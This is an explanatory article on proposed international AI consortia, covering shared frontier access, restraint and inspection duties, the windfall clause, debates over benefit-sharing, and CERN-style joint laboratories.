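# Proposed international AI consortia that offer members shared frontier access

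## What a shared-access consortium offers and what it asks

An international AI consortium is a standing arrangement among states, sometimes with firms, that gives its members a share in advanced AI or in the money it earns. Most exist only as proposals. These include funds that would pay out part of the industry's profits, laboratories that several governments would own together, and agencies that would let a country buy advanced chips only if it admitted inspectors. In spring 2023, the OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed one early version, a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee work on superintelligence. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

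Some of these schemes place no obligations on the states that benefit. Under the others, a member gets frontier access, meaning use of the most capable AI available, in return for accepting duties about what it builds, which inspectors it admits, and how it responds when others break the rules.

### Why there is something to share

The bargain makes sense only because very few countries can build frontier systems themselves. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. Private firms built 91 percent of these models. The United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent.

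Cost explains much of this. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that xAI's Colossus, the most expensive AI supercomputer in March 2025, contained $7 billion of hardware, and finds that the hardware cost of leading systems had nearly doubled every year since 2019. Over the same period, companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from under 40 percent to about 80 percent. The supply chain is even more concentrated. The UN panel lists three firms that each hold at least 80 percent of the world market for their step: ASML in the machines that print the finest chips, TSMC in making those chips, and Nvidia in designing them. Developers also increasingly need a frontier model to help produce the next one, which makes it harder for a country that falls behind to catch up.

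AI computing power is more unevenly distributed when counted by owner than by location. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies hold just over 5 percent of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent early in 2024. The 5 percent figure for China is lower than the 15 percent figure partly because they measure different things. The 15 percent matches the figure in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* for machines located in China, which comes from a dataset covering only 10 to 20 percent of the world total. The 5 percent counts chips by owner and excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

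Governments own little of the technology that frontier access depends on. Even OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from cloud companies, so a state that promises its partners frontier access is usually promising the use of one firm's model on another firm's chips. The UN panel suggests that countries may now need to form coalitions to pool the data, capital, computing power, energy and talent that AI development requires.

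### The forms of access

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, sorts what leading states and firms could share into three groups: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. For a consortium that wants to influence its members' conduct, how easily the giver can withdraw a benefit matters at least as much as which group it belongs to.

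Access through an application programming interface (API) is the easiest kind to withdraw, because the model stays on its operator's machines and users send it requests over a connection that the operator can monitor and switch off.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer. Some firms publish their weights. According to the UN panel, this benefits recipients because they can keep sensitive data at home and the producer cannot revoke their access. But the producer also cannot see or stop misuse, and later users can remove the safeguards with further training.

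How easily a supplier can withdraw access to chips depends on whether they are rented or delivered. A member loses rented chips when the cloud contract ends, but delivered chips normally keep working, and the supplier can only refuse further shipments. Chips are also the form of access that lets a member train its own models, which some consortia would forbid.

Early testing lets a government's experts examine a model before its release, so they can find dangers and repair defences. The Decoder reported that Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, while regulators elsewhere in Europe did not get access. Such testing depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without letting the British institute test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos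 5.1, the FT reports*.

Money is the most flexible benefit for the recipient, but Clare and colleagues doubt that it satisfies a country's wish for a say in how the technology develops. A vote on a consortium's board does, and a member can lose that vote only on terms set in the founding treaty. Unlike the other benefits, published science is also available to non-members and cannot be taken back from a state that misbehaves.

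None of these forms guarantees that a country gains much. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) stresses that people need infrastructure to run the systems, and therefore financing and technical help. The UN panel adds that they also need skills, good data and changes to the way firms work. These needs matter for the bargain as well as for development policy, because a country that cannot yet use frontier AI has little to lose if someone cuts off its access.

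### Restraint, inspection and enforcement

A restraint duty obliges a member not to do something itself. The usual example is a promise not to train models above a FLOP threshold. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation (the letters stand for "floating-point operation"), and the threshold is a limit on how many of them go into training a model. The total is simple to estimate:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × share of capacity in use

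Running 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent of capacity, the average that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* assumes, would take about 3 × 10^25 operations if each chip can perform about 10^15 a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. A limit of 10^25 would forbid that run, while a limit of 10^26 would allow it. Such limits appeal to treaty writers because an outsider can calculate the total from hardware and time, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. However, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Part of that fall comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows increasingly capable models over time.

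An inspection duty requires a member to let others check its activities, for instance by admitting foreign inspectors to a large data centre to count its chips and examine what they have been running. The checks Ho and colleagues describe range in intrusiveness from self-reporting, as in the Paris climate agreement, to inspections partly analogous to the IAEA's safeguards, which combine declarations, accounting and site visits. States fear that inspectors will pass secrets to an adversary. Negotiations over such checks were fraught for chemical weapons and failed for biological weapons. AI inspectors have one advantage, because frontier training still needs a great deal of hardware in one place or under one operator.

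An enforcement duty requires a member to act against others. The main example is export controls, which are laws that forbid the sale or transfer of certain goods or technology to foreigners without government permission. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands already use them to keep certain AI chips and chipmaking machines from China. A consortium might ask every member to do the same, to police smugglers, or to join sanctions.

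This is the easiest of the three duties to neglect. Suppose a proper customs effort costs a member 10 units a year and is worth 2 units to each of 20 members, itself included. The group gains 40 units for an outlay of 10, but the member that does the work gets back only 2 and is 8 worse off than if it had done nothing. In general, when a duty costs *c* and brings a benefit *b* to each of *n* members, a member is better off neglecting it whenever *b* is less than *c*, even though the group is better off having it done whenever *nb* is more than *c*. A country whose companies sell the controlled goods, or earn fees from shipping them onward, has a higher *c* than the other members.

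The incentives are much the same for restraint, but a member that breaks that commitment has to assemble chips, power them and run them for months, which leaves traces. If it refuses an inspection, that is visible the same day. Neglected enforcement is harder to detect because it consists of things a government didn't do, such as read a licence application closely or visit a freight forwarder. From outside, a government that has decided not to look resembles one with too few customs officers, and it can always claim to be short of staff.

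The evidence on chip smuggling shows how hard it would be to assign blame. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that over 100,000 restricted Nvidia chips reached China in 2024, with wide uncertainty, even though the United States wanted the controls and had strong reasons to enforce them. Nobody can tell from such a total which transit country was lax or whether it meant to be. Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling comes anywhere near the millions of chips that China would need to close the gap. But enforcement can be checked to some extent. According to Ho and colleagues, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization monitor whether countries adopt sound regulations, and such bodies sometimes check whether governments apply them.

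### Four bodies, and the problem of getting states to join

Ho and colleagues, eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, describe four idealised international AI institutions. Their taxonomy best shows where shared access fits among the other jobs an international body might do.

| Body | Function | Precedents | Weaknesses the authors name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Bring experts to a common view of opportunities and risks | The UN's climate and biodiversity panels; the ozone assessment panel | Little research to draw on; political pressure on the experts |
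| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them, perhaps check compliance | ICAO; the Financial Action Task Force; the IAEA | Standards lag behind the technology; the scope is hard to fix; states may not take part |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Acquire or develop frontier systems and spread access to them | Gavi (vaccines); the Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis, malaria); the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreads technology with dangerous uses; many societies lack the means to benefit |
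| AI Safety Project | Do technical safety research together on a large scale | CERN (particle physics); ITER (nuclear fusion) | Firms may refuse access to their models; researchers leave the places where AI is built |

The UN's scientific panel now closely resembles the first of these. The Collaborative is the one that would distribute access. Ho and colleagues describe a partnership of governments and companies that would mostly buy the systems it distributes, much as Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for vaccines. It could pay for systems that work in neglected languages, set prices that poorer countries can afford, and obtain deeper access than firms usually grant to outsiders.

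The paper also suggests a second purpose for the Collaborative, which it calls more speculative. Membership and access to the Collaborative's safe technology could encourage countries to join a regime with real obligations, such as stricter regulation or limits on military AI. This responds to a recurring concern in the paper that the Governance Organization's standards would achieve nothing unless states adopted them. Other incentives it lists are a shared belief in the danger, money and technical help, and restrictions on importing AI from uncertified countries, much as states close their airspace to flights from countries without ICAO certification.

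The two purposes conflict. Development policy would give access first to the countries that have the least, whatever their record, while an incentive works only if the Collaborative is willing to refuse access. The most capable technology is the most likely to tempt a reluctant state, but it is also the most dangerous to spread. Ho and colleagues would address this at admission, by excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends or by making participation in the regime a precondition of membership. Their sketch has no procedure for a member that joins in good faith and later neglects its duties.

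The value of the offer is also in doubt. Clare and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that API prices for advanced models are falling fast. If governments can get nearly the same access on the market, few will accept inspectors to get it from a consortium. The UN panel, however, expects national security concerns to restrict access to the most powerful models, which would leave a consortium something scarce to offer. The incentive to join is probably strong only while the best models remain far ahead of the freely available ones.

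### Two questions for every proposal

A consortium's treaty has to state which benefits depend on which duties, because it can list both without connecting them. The Carnegie Endowment expects AI governance to grow into a patchwork of institutions, none with authority over the others, and treats benefit sharing and collective security as separate functions within it. A state could then get access from one institution while ignoring another, unless a written rule made its access conditional on meeting its duties to both. The rule also has to specify which duties it covers, since one that ties chip deliveries to inspections does not enforce export controls.

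The second question is who may withdraw access, and on what evidence. There was no agreed answer on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company switched both off for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which gives only the company's account, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

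Washington lifted the order about three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The Commerce Secretary kept the right to reimpose it, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch". The order had not accused their countries of breaking any rule. The threat of losing access gives a government little reason to behave well if it can lose access whatever it does. A consortium that relies on that threat therefore has to decide in advance who judges a member's conduct, what counts as proof, and whether the member gets a hearing before losing access.

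## Sharing profits and access without duties for states

Under some proposals, states receive benefits without promising anything in return, so nobody has to judge their conduct. The oldest, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), starts from a moral "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. He thought companies could accept this and still make money. A firm might adopt a "windfall clause", under which its shareholders would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole would receive the rest. The promise costs a firm almost nothing as long as its chance of reaching the ceiling is tiny.

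### A promise from firms to a fund

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops Bostrom's suggestion into the outline of a contract. A firm that signs it promises to donate part of any extremely large future profits to a distributor. The distributor would spend the money or pass it on, and could sue if the firm failed to pay.

The size of the donation depends on the firm's annual pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy, so the thresholds rise as the world gets richer. O'Keefe and colleagues use 1 percent of GWP as a rough threshold for a windfall. A shorter conference version, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), instead defines a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without transformative breakthroughs in AI. The test based on GWP is easier to enforce because a court can find a firm's profit in its accounts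 but would struggle to decide which breakthrough produced the profit.

The 2020 report offers the following schedule as an illustration. The last column follows from the rates by arithmetic.

| Annual profit as a share of GWP | Rate on profit within the bracket | Donation at the top of the bracket, as a share of all the firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
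| 1 to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| 10 to 100% | 50% | about 47% |

The brackets work like those of an income tax. Suppose the world economy produces $100 trillion a year and one firm makes a profit of $2 trillion, or 2 percent of that. The firm owes nothing on its first $100 billion, 1 percent of the next $900 billion ($9 billion) and 20 percent of the remaining $1 trillion ($200 billion). It would donate $209 billion in total, a little over 10 percent of its profit. Shared equally among 8 billion people, that is about $26 each.

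The 1 percent bracket would raise little money, but a firm that has already made small payments will find it harder to claim later that it never meant to be legally bound. The bracket also lets the distributor practise distributing money while the sums are modest.

Using 2018 profits, O'Keefe and colleagues found only one company above the first bracket, the Saudi state oil firm Aramco. Apple, the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 percent of gross world product (GWP). By 2024 Apple had also exceeded the first bracket, reporting about $123 billion of pre-tax income for that financial year. The World Bank puts 2024 GWP at about $111 trillion, so payments would have started at 0.1 percent of that, or $111 billion. Had Apple signed, it would have owed 1 percent of the $12 billion above that threshold, or about $120 million, roughly a thousandth of its profit. The 20 percent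 rate would have started at $1.1 trillion.

Only profit counts towards these thresholds. A developer with $120 billion in sales and $130 billion in costs would owe nothing, and AI companies spend heavily on computing power long before they make a profit. The "annualised revenue" they often announce, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, therefore does not show whether they would owe anything.

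### Making the promise binding

Courts usually decline to enforce a promise to make a gift. O'Keefe and colleagues see two ways to make such a promise enforceable under American law. The distributor could give something in return, for instance by publicising the firm's donations, which would make the clause an ordinary contract. American courts have also long favoured charities that rely on a donor's pledge. California and New York require that someone has acted on the pledge, but O'Keefe and colleagues think setting up a distributor would be enough.

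Company law is the harder test, because directors have to act in the company's interest. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, allow "reasonable" donations and take 10 percent of taxable income as a guide. A firm well into the third bracket would have to give more than that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should look at what the promise was expected to cost when the directors made it, just as it would value share options as of the day they were granted.

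In a deliberately simple calculation, a firm in 2019 has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments would be worth about $65 billion in 2019 if they were certain, so the expected cost at a 1 percent chance is about $649 million. That is roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. In return, the firm might gain goodwill, recruit more easily among researchers who value such commitments, and face less risk of a government seizing its assets.

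The offer may not stay open. By the same arithmetic, the expected cost at a 20 percent chance is $13 billion, which directors would have much more trouble defending to shareholders. The authors accept that the firms most likely to earn a windfall will become less willing to sign as their prospects improve. A shareholder would have about three years from the signing to sue, so a firm that signed early would be fairly safe from a late challenge.

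A promise to an outside body also protects against the firm later changing its mind. The report cites OpenAI as a precedent because in 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved the rest for its mission. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A firm can change its own corporate structure if its owners and regulators agree, but an outside distributor with a contract would have its own claim.

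### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible distributors. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts in fields such as public health and economics to give grants to the projects that did the most good per dollar. Its managers could not approve grants that mainly helped their own country, and the fund could limit how much any one nation received. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary and could pay people directly or invest on their behalf. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams of specialists to apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, under a board that might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

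Governments appear in these sketches as overseers, project hosts and possible recipients. The definition of "firm" is broad enough to include a nation that builds AI itself, but such a nation would sign as a donor and promise only money.

The clause does not constrain states, because a contract binds only the parties that sign it. A government that trains a forbidden model or turns away inspectors breaks none of the clause's terms, so the firm still owes the same donation and the distributor still owes the same duties to its beneficiaries.

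A distributor might be able to add conditions of its own. The report already suggests some for other purposes, such as requiring grant recipients to publicise the donor, or cutting off one of several trusts if a government has corrupted it. A grant-making fund could also refuse projects in countries that reject inspection. But managers who must do the most good per dollar would find it hard to justify stopping a malaria programme because the country's government had bought smuggled chips, and the report recommends giving an outside watchdog the right to sue managers who stray from the fund's purpose. A trust that pays individuals is even less suitable, since stopping its payments would punish people who had no part in their government's decision. The distributor would also need a way to find out which governments had broken the rules.

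Even with all that in place, the threat would have no effect until some firm earned a windfall, which may never happen. It would then matter least to the states with the most advanced AI. A rich country that hosts the leading developers does not need the grants, and it can tax the same profits because a private contract cannot override a tax law. One proposal for an allied project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes profit shares depend on good standing, which requires the states themselves to take on obligations.

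### Objections to the clause

The clause has weaknesses even as a plain transfer of money. Investors might prefer a rival that had not signed, because it could offer them all of its future profits, and this would leave the more public-spirited firm short of capital. O'Keefe and colleagues' best answer is to pay the distributor in non-voting shares, which would let the firm raise money by offering new investors a prior claim on profits. They concede that if the clause could not avoid creating bad incentives, it might not be worth pursuing. They are less concerned about a loss of innovation, since very little of a firm's present value depends on profits above 1 percent of gross world product, and the clause never takes more than half of an extra dollar of profit.

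A firm that earned a windfall would have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and so a strong incentive to avoid sharing it. The paper discusses several ways it might try. If the firm moved profits to a subsidiary, a clause covering the whole corporate group would still count them. If it paid everything to shareholders first, it would break the law, because dividends can come only from what remains after debts. If it sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the price would count as profit and the distributor would take its share, so the owners would gain nothing unless the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

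The argument about a sale assumes that everyone can already see what the AI is worth. A firm that moved its most promising research to an unbound company years earlier, when nobody could put a price on it, might owe the distributor very little. The paper does not claim to have closed every loophole. It also acknowledges that a signatory that owed a lot under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, able to outspend or intimidate those trying to collect. One proposed remedy is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court.

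In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, an essay for the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue that by the time the clause pays out, inequality will already be extreme and the AI's owners will have enough political power to overturn or ignore the commitment. They also doubt that governments would let a firm grow so large. The Bell System, America's telephone monopoly, was broken up after its revenue peaked in the 1970s at, by their estimate, about 0.4 percent of world output.

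Huang and Manning prefer what they call predistribution, which means spreading the ability to earn from AI before the wealth accumulates. Their suggestions include wider ownership of AI companies, international pools of computing power, better internet infrastructure, systems that work in more languages, and tools that extend what workers can do rather than replace them.

One of their figures makes the clause look much weaker than it is. They write that a firm with profits of 10 percent of world output would donate about 1.81 percent of those profits, but the schedule sets the donation at about 1.81 percent of *world output*, which is 18 percent of the firm's profits. The complaint that billions of people would share less than 2 percent of the firm's profits is therefore wrong, though the argument about timing does not depend on it.

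O'Keefe and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They present the clause as a tool for one unlikely scenario and want other policies for the rest. They prefer it to national taxes mainly because governments spend most of their tax revenue at home, whereas a distributor could spend anywhere, and they would let a well-designed global tax replace it. They concede more of the criticism about power, since the clause distributes the profits from advanced AI but leaves the firm in control of the technology. A country that wants a say in how others develop AI would not get one through the clause.

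Predistribution comes closer to giving countries that say, but it also makes the question of duties harder to avoid. A recipient might use its share of an international pool of chips to train a dangerous model, which it could not do with a health grant.

### Three motives for sharing

Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues distinguish three motives for sharing AI in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. The first is economic development. They cite nearly 700 million people living in extreme poverty and only 17 percent of Sustainable Development Goal targets being on course for 2030. The second is technological self-determination, the wish of poorer countries to shape AI themselves and depend less on foreign suppliers. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share AI to win partners, enforce its export controls, open markets for its companies or persuade others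 to accept safety rules.

A giver's or recipient's motive affects which benefit it prefers. Money suits development because a government can spend it on whatever its people need most. Countries seeking self-determination need chips, data and trained engineers. A state with geopolitical aims has reason to favour access that it can monitor and switch off, which creates the kind of dependence that countries seeking self-determination want to escape. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use sharing for coercion, and add that those with geopolitical motives may see this as an advantage.

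They also warn of problems that could arise even if nobody intends coercion. Markets may spread AI quickly enough to make special schemes redundant. The parties' interests may be too far apart for a deal, leading states may be unwilling to give up anything valuable, and wider access may put dangerous capabilities in more hands. The authors would therefore start with basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development, which carry little risk, and negotiate anything more ambitious in a forum such as the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

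Several mechanisms could raise the money without a windfall clause. Dennis and colleagues mention a multilateral fund and an "AI Growth Bond", which would buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Unlike the clause, a fund that owned shares could pay something before any firm became enormous. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, paired with controlled transfers of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries.

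*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, defines benefit-sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines the redistribution of economic gains, the transfer of technology and skills, and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. This resembles the IAEA's approach of providing technical assistance alongside inspections.

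"Conditions of safety" can limit what a supplier shares or impose duties on the recipient. A supplier might share a medical model with everyone and withhold one that can design pathogens, without requiring recipients to promise anything. Or it might share the more dangerous model with any country that agrees to guard it and admit inspectors, and a consortium could then enforce those duties.

### Payment for commitments, or a new dependence

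Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, argues for offering benefits in exchange for action by the recipients. For example, he proposes that the United States give its allies monitored access to advanced models that are not sold to the public. In return, the allies would act at home to stop the spread of AI that others could use as a weapon. Both sides would gain, and allies that might not otherwise take such measures would have a reason to do so.

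The supplier could offer a model built for one purpose, such as healthcare, or a general one that is one to three generations behind the best. It could also filter the answers, slow the system down, limit how many copies run at once, or inspect how customers use it. Justen calls such access benefit-sharing as long as it leaves the balance of power between the two states largely unchanged. Handing over model weights or a veto over the development of new systems would be power-sharing, and he thinks the United States might have to offer that much if it wanted a rival such as China to give up its most advanced work. A state that gave up that work would fear that the United States could later take back the benefits and keep the technology.

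Allies have a milder version of the same fear. If the supplier can end access at any moment, it can easily punish a member that breaks its word, but the access is also worth less to a member that keeps it. Justen accepts that revocable benefits need more credibility, and he first proposes a record of kept promises. The American order of June 2026 damaged that record by cutting off Anthropic's foreign users without accusing their governments of anything. He also suggests outside oversight, steps that each side can reverse, and deposits that a party would forfeit if it broke the agreement.

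Justen warns that if the United States rewards countries for slowing down their AI programmes, some may speed them up first to have more to bargain with. An unconditional fund avoids this problem because countries can't get more from it by appearing dangerous.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object to the strategic approach as a whole. They argue that when the United States or China shares AI to gain influence, it strengthens its own position and makes poorer countries choose a patron. Those countries stay dependent on foreign technology in the short term and have little voice in governing it later. Wiaterek and Snoeij point to earlier promises of sharing that brought poorer states little. Countries that supplied genetic resources for medical research have seldom received the resulting vaccines and other products, and most nations remain far behind in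 space exploration despite the UN's call for it to benefit all humankind.

These cases are good evidence that powerful states and companies neglect vague promises, but weaker evidence against conditions. In the medical case, poorer countries had handed over something valuable and lacked an effective way to claim what they were owed, which is a reason to write firmer obligations for the side that promised benefits. Wiaterek and Snoeij themselves want poorer countries to gain more bargaining power. They suggest India as a possible champion, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market and could demand both frontier access and the means to build its own systems.

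The objection that duties exclude some states is stronger when those duties cost money to fulfil. A poor state might agree to set up an AI regulator, secure its data centres and train customs officers to recognise restricted chips but, unlike a rich state, lack the money to do it all. A strict rule would then deny it access for being poor. A consortium could avoid this by paying for the inspectors and equipment, or by judging whether a government had made an honest effort, though effort is difficult to assess from outside.

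The two camps disagree less about dangerous technology than about the rest. Wiaterek and Snoeij also co-wrote the nineteen-author Oxford framework, which includes non-proliferation as one of its three parts. One possible compromise would give every country a basic package of money, infrastructure and low-risk systems, whatever its government did, and reserve the most capable models for states that accept duties. Poor countries would then keep the basic package even during a dispute over inspections, but the consortium would have less leverage, since a member that broke the rules would lose only its access to the most capable models.

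## Joint laboratories on the model of CERN

The members of a joint laboratory pay for its work together and share the results, whereas a fund or an access scheme separates givers from recipients. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European states set up in Geneva in the 1950s. It has lasted for seventy years even though anyone can read its results without joining, which makes it an odd precedent for a consortium meant to reward members with access. "CERN for AI" has nevertheless become a popular name for several different plans.

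### What CERN asks of its members

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the organisation from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Each member pays a share of the costs based on its average national income over three recent years. The Council, in which every government has one vote, resets the shares every three years by a two-thirds majority and can reduce the contribution of a country with a low income per head. A state that joins late also pays towards the machines already bought, which lowers the other members' contributions.

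The Convention requires little else of members. They must make it easy for scientists and technical information to move between countries, but a government may withhold anything it thinks would harm its security. Members can also run their own accelerators, and the Convention requires CERN to try to avoid duplicating research that national institutes are already doing.

A CERN member that stops paying its dues loses its vote only when its debt exceeds its dues for the current year and the previous one combined. A country that owes 10 million francs a year and pays nothing can still vote in the second year, when it owes 20 million, but not in the third. Two-thirds of all the members can let it keep voting if the cause was beyond its control. The same majority, now 17 votes out of 25, can end the membership of a state that fails to meet its obligations. If members disagree about what the Convention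 means and the Council cannot settle the matter, the dispute goes to the International Court of Justice.

States can also leave. According to CERN's *Our Member States*, Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969, though Spain rejoined in 1983.

Eleven other countries, among them India, Brazil and Ukraine, are associate members. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017) describes the terms. An associate pays at least 10 percent of what it would owe as a full member, with a minimum of 1 million Swiss francs a year. Its scientists can join CERN's programmes, its citizens can hold fixed-term posts and its companies can bid for contracts, but the country's contribution limits how many posts and how much business it gets. Its delegates attend most Council meetings without a vote, according to CERN's guide to participation.

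A country that wants full membership must first spend at least two years as an associate, paying 25 percent of the full contribution at first and more over time. The Council can use this period to check on the applicant. In March 2022 a CERN task force visited Cyprus, which has been an associate since 2016, to find out whether it was meeting its obligations and was ready to join.

CERN can adjust staff posts, contracts and voting rights according to how much a country pays, but it cannot limit access to its physics results in the same way, because they are published in journals.

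### The break with Russia

CERN excluded Russia over its February 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia had been an observer, which could attend open Council meetings but not vote, and its institutes worked at CERN under a cooperation agreement. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one side gives at least six months' notice.

CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine. CERN's *Decision-making in respect of renewal of the International Cooperation Agreement* (2022) states that deciding the agreement's future required a two-thirds majority of all member states. In December 2023, CERN (2023) announced its final decision to end cooperation when the agreements expired, on 27 June 2024 for Belarus and 30 November 2024 for Russia. Scientists of either nationality who worked for institutions elsewhere could stay. Physics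 Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that one nuclear-physics laboratory was exempt.

CERN ended cooperation with Russia because of the war in Ukraine, not because of unpaid bills or broken laboratory rules. CERN's *Solidarity with Ukraine* states that aggression and war are contrary to everything the organisation stands for. A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

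CERN's separation from Russia is a weak precedent for punishing a member. Russia was never a member, so the CERN Council did not have to use its power of expulsion or prove a breach. It let a contract with Russia expire, and the separation was complete only 33 months after the invasion of Ukraine.

The expiry date is the feature most worth copying, because a consortium that granted access for a fixed term could decline to renew it without first establishing that the member had done something wrong. The drawback is that even members in good standing would have to worry about every renewal.

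### The price of a European laboratory

In her programme for 2024 to 2029, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources much as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has since described in two reports what such an institution might look like.

The first report, *CERN for AI* (2024) by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, is mostly about scale. It estimates that the laboratory would cost €31.5 billion over three years (range €30 billion to €35 billion). The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which combines two AI chips. Connecting them would cost another €5 billion, and buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure would cost €6.5 billion. Employing 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year would cost €4.5 billion, and energy and other running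 costs would make up the remaining €2.5 billion.

The laboratory's average annual budget would be about ten times CERN's, which Tsesmelis put at roughly 1.1 billion Swiss francs in 2017. American companies are spending far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At that rate, the four companies spend the equivalent of the laboratory's three-year budget in less than three weeks, although their total also pays for data centres that do other work.

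Juijn and colleagues chose 200,000 superchips so that the laboratory could compete with the leading private developers by 2026. They warned that a cheaper effort would probably produce inferior models that hardly anyone would use. Their figure now looks too low to make the laboratory competitive.

The plan's proponents would argue that Europe should not try to beat the American companies by copying their method. They want three to ten research programmes on neglected approaches to trustworthy AI, such as systems with mathematical guarantees about their behaviour. If the plan fails, the laboratory could rent out its chips. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it is less reassuring for a government that joined to get frontier access, because the laboratory might do excellent science and still have a worse model than those the American companies sell.

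### Members, votes and security

The second report, *Building CERN for AI*, is an institutional blueprint from the Centre for Future Generations (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025). It recommends a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to run research with public and private partners. It rejects CERN's legal form because a new treaty organisation would take years to negotiate. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, is a Joint Undertaking and was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. A Joint Undertaking can also pay competitive salaries, admit countries outside the EU and distribute profits to its members.

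The founders would be the EU states, their partners in the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. National political representatives would sit on the governing board, and companies would only advise it. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest weighting votes partly by how much each country has invested, which is closer to the voting system of the satellite consortium Intelsat than to CERN's rule of one vote per state.

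Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and get products that run in the cloud, along with research that carries no security risk. Both kinds of member would have to meet criteria set in advance, possibly including democracy, human rights and the rule of law, with stricter standards for full members. The board could also refuse access to a company from a full-member country if the company had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

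The security rules follow the same division. Juijn and colleagues use a five-level scale from the American think tank RAND. Most research would stay at levels 1 and 2, which protect against amateurs and opportunistic professionals. Dangerous models and some defensive work would need level 3, meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, or level 4, meant to stop most operations by the leading state hacking agencies. Staff with access would face occasional integrity tests. Any government that wanted the sensitive research would first have to meet strict cybersecurity requirements.

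The plan includes limited inspections to check those requirements. They would cover only the places where a government stores the laboratory's secrets, so a member could comply fully while training a dangerous model in a nearby national data centre.

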